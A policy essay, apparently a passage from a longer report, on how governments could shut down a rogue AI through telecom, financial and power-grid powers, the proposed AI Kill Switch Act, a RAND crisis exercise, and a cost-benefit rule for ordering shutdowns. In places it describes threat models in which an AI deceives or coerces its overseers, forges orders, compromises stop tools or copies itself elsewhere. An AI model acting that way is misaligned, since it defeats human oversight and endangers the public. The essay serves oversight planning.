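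The government also has a written procedure for cutting mobile service. In July 2005, after bombings on London's transport system, American authorities switched off mobile service in four New York road tunnels without telling the carriers or the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by the presidential advisory committee NSTAC, describes the disorder this caused and the procedure that followed, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303).

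Under SOP 303, a state's homeland security adviser or an official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides to cut service in an area as small as a tunnel or as large as a city and its suburbs. A federal coordinating centre asks the official a fixed list of questions to check that the cut is necessary. It then notifies the carriers and confirms that the order is genuine. Restoring service follows a similar process.

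Any faster system for AI emergencies would need something like this, because carriers must know whose instructions to trust, especially if the AI could forge an order. But SOP 303 applies only to wireless networks, and outsiders can't tell how well it would work. The privacy group EPIC sued for the text but got only a redacted version, after an appeals court accepted in 2015 that releasing the rest could endanger lives.

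### American powers over payments and markets

The main American law for freezing money is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury can then freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It doesn't need a court order, and banks must comply as soon as it lists a target.

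An AI system built in California and running in Ohio would not obviously qualify, although copies on foreign servers might give the president an argument that it did. Ownership could be another problem. In 2022 the Treasury used IEEPA against Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury couldn't block parts of the program, because nobody could own or control them and so they were not property. Coins held by a rogue AI would be easier to treat as property, but a court might still have to decide whose they were.

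A law from the banking crisis of March 1933 lets the president stop the business of every bank in the Federal Reserve System during a proclaimed emergency, even if there is no foreign threat. Nobody has tried this in an economy with instant payments.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in one security for up to ten business days. To suspend all share trading, it must notify the president, and the president must reply that he or she does not disapprove. The SEC seems never to have used this second power; the exchanges themselves decided to close in September 2001. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates futures, and it suspended trading in grain futures for two days in January 1980 after the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union.

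The times in this table are rough estimates, and they assume that officials already agree on what to do.

| Power | Main condition | What it can stop | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706, wires | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Fixed networks | Hours for the first carriers; over a day nationally |
| Section 706, radio | Any proclaimed national emergency | Mobile and other radio networks | Hours |
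| SOP 303 | Decision by a state or DHS official | Mobile service, up to a metropolitan area | Under an hour to a few hours |
| IEEPA | Emergency with a largely foreign source | Property with a foreign interest | Hours for a named target |
| 1933 banking law | Proclaimed emergency | Business of Federal Reserve member banks | Hours |
| SEC suspension | President does not disapprove | All share trading for up to 90 days | Under an hour to a few hours |

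### Britain, the European Union and China

British ministers have clearer authority over networks. Under the Communications Act 2003, they can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to restrict or suspend a provider's service to protect public safety or national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows much broader emergency regulations. No government has yet made any, and they would lapse after seven days unless Parliament approved them.

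In the EU, decisions to cut networks belong mainly to national governments. In May 2024, France blocked TikTok for two weeks during riots in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. France's highest administrative court ruled the block unlawful, but only in April 2025. At the EU level, the AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model, but such an order would not stop a stolen copy from running.

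China could probably act fastest. Its Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on communications in particular regions with the State Council's approval, and three state-owned companies carry most of the traffic. The authorities cut most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months from July 2009, before that law existed.

### Why cutting the power is slow too

If network law is so awkward, officials might think of switching off the electricity instead. Colgan and colleagues at Brown University examined this in October 2026 and concluded that American officials could not do it both quickly and lawfully. They place a power cut on the last rung of a ladder of responses:

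1. The developer and the company using the AI monitor it for signs of trouble.
2. They voluntarily disconnect it or revoke its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building.
5. The government compels network companies to disconnect the building.
6. A utility or grid operator cuts off its electricity.

A power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware that nobody else can or will stop. Legal authority to order one might matter less if civilisation were at stake, because officials might then simply ignore the law. Earlier steps to stop the AI could fail because the developer refuses to act or can't, because the AI has compromised the tools for stopping it, or because people can't agree that they have lost control. These failures might not be independent, since a capable AI could cause all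 of them by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

Rung five is difficult because a shared data centre can house dozens of carriers, and officials would have to contact each of them, along with the exchange points and the building's owner. If one company refused, officials would have to find a law that applied to it.

Backup power is the main technical obstacle on rung six. In July 2026, a power line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, made data centres switch to their own generators, and demand on the regional grid fell by more than 3 gigawatts within seconds (ServerNews, *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей*, 2026). The same month, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their generators during a heatwave (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026). Many sites store enough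 diesel for a day or more, and some new AI data centres generate all their own power. Officials would therefore also have to send people into the building to stop the generators, or wait for the fuel to run out.

If companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) notes that an agent might copy itself elsewhere in the time this takes. But courts can move quickly when the government has prepared its case. In April 2011 the US Justice Department obtained a temporary restraining order against Coreflood, a network of infected computers. The order let officials replace the criminals' command servers and tell the infected machines to stop running the malware. A judge can issue such an order within hours, without hearing the other side first. Most of the delay would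 come from gathering evidence and working out whom to name.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require some AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The bill would give the government no new power over the internet or finance.

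Under the proposed House bill, the homeland security secretary could order AI companies to use a kill switch after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists triggers including a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. According to PolicyRisk, a company that received an order would have to confirm that it had complied and preserve the model's weights and activity records, which investigators would need. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for not having a switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The higher maximum is 4,000 times the usual maximum fine for a company under section 706.

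One of the sponsors, Rep. Ted Lieu, said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (*AI kill switch bill*, Lieu's office, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

The bill would be most useful while the developer still controls the machines. It would probably not help in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, because the firm running the agent is too small to be covered and the developer does not control the firm's version. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

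The US government can use existing law to take a model offline if the company cooperates. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, Roll Call reports, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Even an order against one company's product can therefore affect many more people than officials intended.

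In September the British government rejected a similar last-resort power over AI. The most powerful systems come from the United States, a difficulty that the headline of Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) points to. The power would work only on computers in Britain or on companies willing to obey a British order. We should therefore expect little from it, but that is a weak reason to reject it, because somebody would still need to stop a copy running in a British data centre. British ministers currently have clearer authority to suspend a phone company than to halt an AI model.

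### How uncertainty about the attacker changes the choice

All these powers depend on officials knowing what they are facing. RAND tested what happens when they don't in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50 participants in four groups played senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

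In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants who suspected China regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help.

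The second round was set a week later, when participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world. Many then thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. In the July 2026 incident, it also took OpenAI about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to connect the attack to its own agents.

Not knowing who was behind an attack would also create legal problems. A Chinese attack would fit section 706's "threat of war" and IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat far better than an American company's runaway agents would. If officials waited for proof of who was responsible, they might learn that the source was domestic and that they had weaker authority to act.

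Participants found some measures worth taking regardless of who was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four runs, they doubted that the United States could shut down the affected kinds of systems on a wide scale. They asked which machines they could switch off selectively and what the side effects would be. But uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive action.

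The four role-playing sessions show that experienced people, given the same facts, can want incompatible responses because they disagree about the cause. But four sessions can't predict what a real government would do, and the scenario had the AI spreading almost everywhere within a week.

### A rule for deciding

One way to make such disagreements explicit is to compare the expected benefit of a shutdown with its cost. Officials should order it only if

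p × q × L > C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is right, and q is how much the shutdown would reduce the chance of catastrophe if the alarm is right. L is the loss from the catastrophe, and C is the cost of the shutdown, which the public bears even if the alarm is false.

Suppose officials think the alarm is as likely to be right as wrong, so p is 0.5. They expect a shutdown to cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, say from 30 to 20 per cent, so q is 0.1. The shutdown costs $100 billion, roughly the cost of five days offline for a US-sized economy in the middle case above. Multiplying p by q gives 0.05, so the shutdown is worth ordering only if L is more than $2 trillion.

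Two trillion dollars is about 7 per cent of a year's American output. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules, which makes $2 trillion equivalent to about 150,000 deaths. A rogue AI that steals money or disrupts a few companies would do far less harm than that, but one that could help start a pandemic might do harm on that scale.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

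| Situation | p | q | C | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.1 | $100 billion | $2 trillion |
| Ten false alarms for every real one | 0.09 | 0.1 | $100 billion | $11 trillion |
| Order in the first hour | 0.2 | 0.4 | $100 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Order after a week | 0.95 | 0.01 | $100 billion | $10.5 trillion |
| Narrow measure only | 0.5 | 0.08 | $1 billion | $25 billion |
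| National shutdown on top of the narrow measure | 0.5 | 0.02 more | $100 billion more | $10 trillion |

False alarms matter because real emergencies are rare. If a real emergency occurs once in 20 years and a convincing false alarm occurs every two years, a government that responds to every alarm will order 11 shutdowns in 20 years, ten of them in response to false alarms. All 11 would cost $1.1 trillion in total, and people would probably stop cooperating long before the real emergency.

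The table also shows that a shutdown order is easier to justify in the first hour than a week later, even though the alarm is probably wrong in the first hour and almost certainly right a week later. If the AI used the delay to prepare for the cut, q could be negative, and then no loss, however large, would justify the shutdown.

The rule only tests whether a shutdown is better than doing nothing, but officials can also wait. If L is $4 trillion and the other values match the starting case, ordering the shutdown now has an expected net benefit of $100 billion. If one more day would settle whether the alarm is real, waiting would avoid the cost of shutting down for a false alarm. Waiting would be better as long as q stayed above 0.075, that is, if the shutdown lost less than a quarter of its effect during that day.

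Whether a national shutdown is worth ordering depends most on the narrower options available. Suspending suspicious accounts and disconnecting a few data centres might achieve most of the benefit for a hundredth of the cost. If so, officials should judge a national shutdown by what it adds, which in the table is two percentage points for another $100 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act's damage threshold of $100 million makes sense for switching off one company's model, but a five-day national shutdown would cost a thousand times that amount.

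### Whether anyone could know the numbers

A fair objection to this rule is that nobody could know these probabilities in a crisis. There are no past catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate p or q, and the AI might be falsifying the evidence. When L is enormous, the rule also calls for a shutdown at very small probabilities. If L is ten years of world output, about $1,200 trillion, a shutdown costing $100 billion is worth ordering whenever p × q exceeds 1 in 12,000. No official can tell a probability of 1 in 12,000 from 1 in a million, so the rule could justify a shutdown after almost any frightening alarm.

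Gruetzemacher suggests comparing the damage from the incident with the damage a shutdown would do. The comparison avoids some of this difficulty, because officials can observe damage more easily than they can estimate a probability. But an AI that is still copying itself may not have done much damage yet, and by the time it has, the best moment for a shutdown will probably have passed.

The rule is more useful before a crisis than during one. Experts can debate q for months, and exercises can show how long a cut takes and what still gets through. Officials could then turn the results into conditions they can check quickly, for example that the developer's own stop command has failed and that two independent teams have found copies on outside machines. They would still be guessing at probabilities, but they would have done so calmly and let others challenge their guesses. They could also set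 a minimum p for very large losses, so that the size of an imagined disaster could never justify a shutdown by itself.

### Abuse of emergency powers

A government might also use a shutdown power when there is no emergency, and that risk belongs in C. In August 2011, officials of San Francisco's BART transit system cut mobile service in four stations for three hours to hinder a protest over a police shooting, according to EPIC. Iran's whitelist outlasted the emergencies used to justify it. Opderbeck warns in *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* that a power to disrupt the internet for security can be as dangerous to democracy as a hacker attack. In *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, Stan (2026) raises a similar concern about the AI Kill Switch Act, which would leave the decision to whichever administration is in office.

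The power to order a shutdown has an expected cost even in years when nobody uses it. If creating the power adds a 1 per cent chance each year of a wrongful shutdown costing $100 billion, the expected cost is $1 billion a year. That figure excludes the protests people don't hold because they fear a shutdown. The risk is harder to judge when the rules for using the power are secret.

Legislators can set limits on shutdown powers in advance. The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act, proposed in 2020, would have allowed the president to use section 706 only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security. According to Rep. Eshoo's office, the action would also have had to be narrowly tailored and the least restrictive way to counter the threat. The president would have had to notify congressional leaders before acting or within 12 hours afterwards. A similar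 law for AI emergencies could also make shutdown orders expire after a day or two unless a judge approves an extension.

Such limits would give carriers and courts a clear reason to refuse an unlawful order, though they would not stop a president determined to ignore them. They could also speed up compliance with a lawful order, because a company that knew the conditions beforehand would have less to dispute. Judges, legislators and journalists would need working connections to enforce the limits during a shutdown, so a government should include them on its list of essential users, along with the hospitals and engineers.
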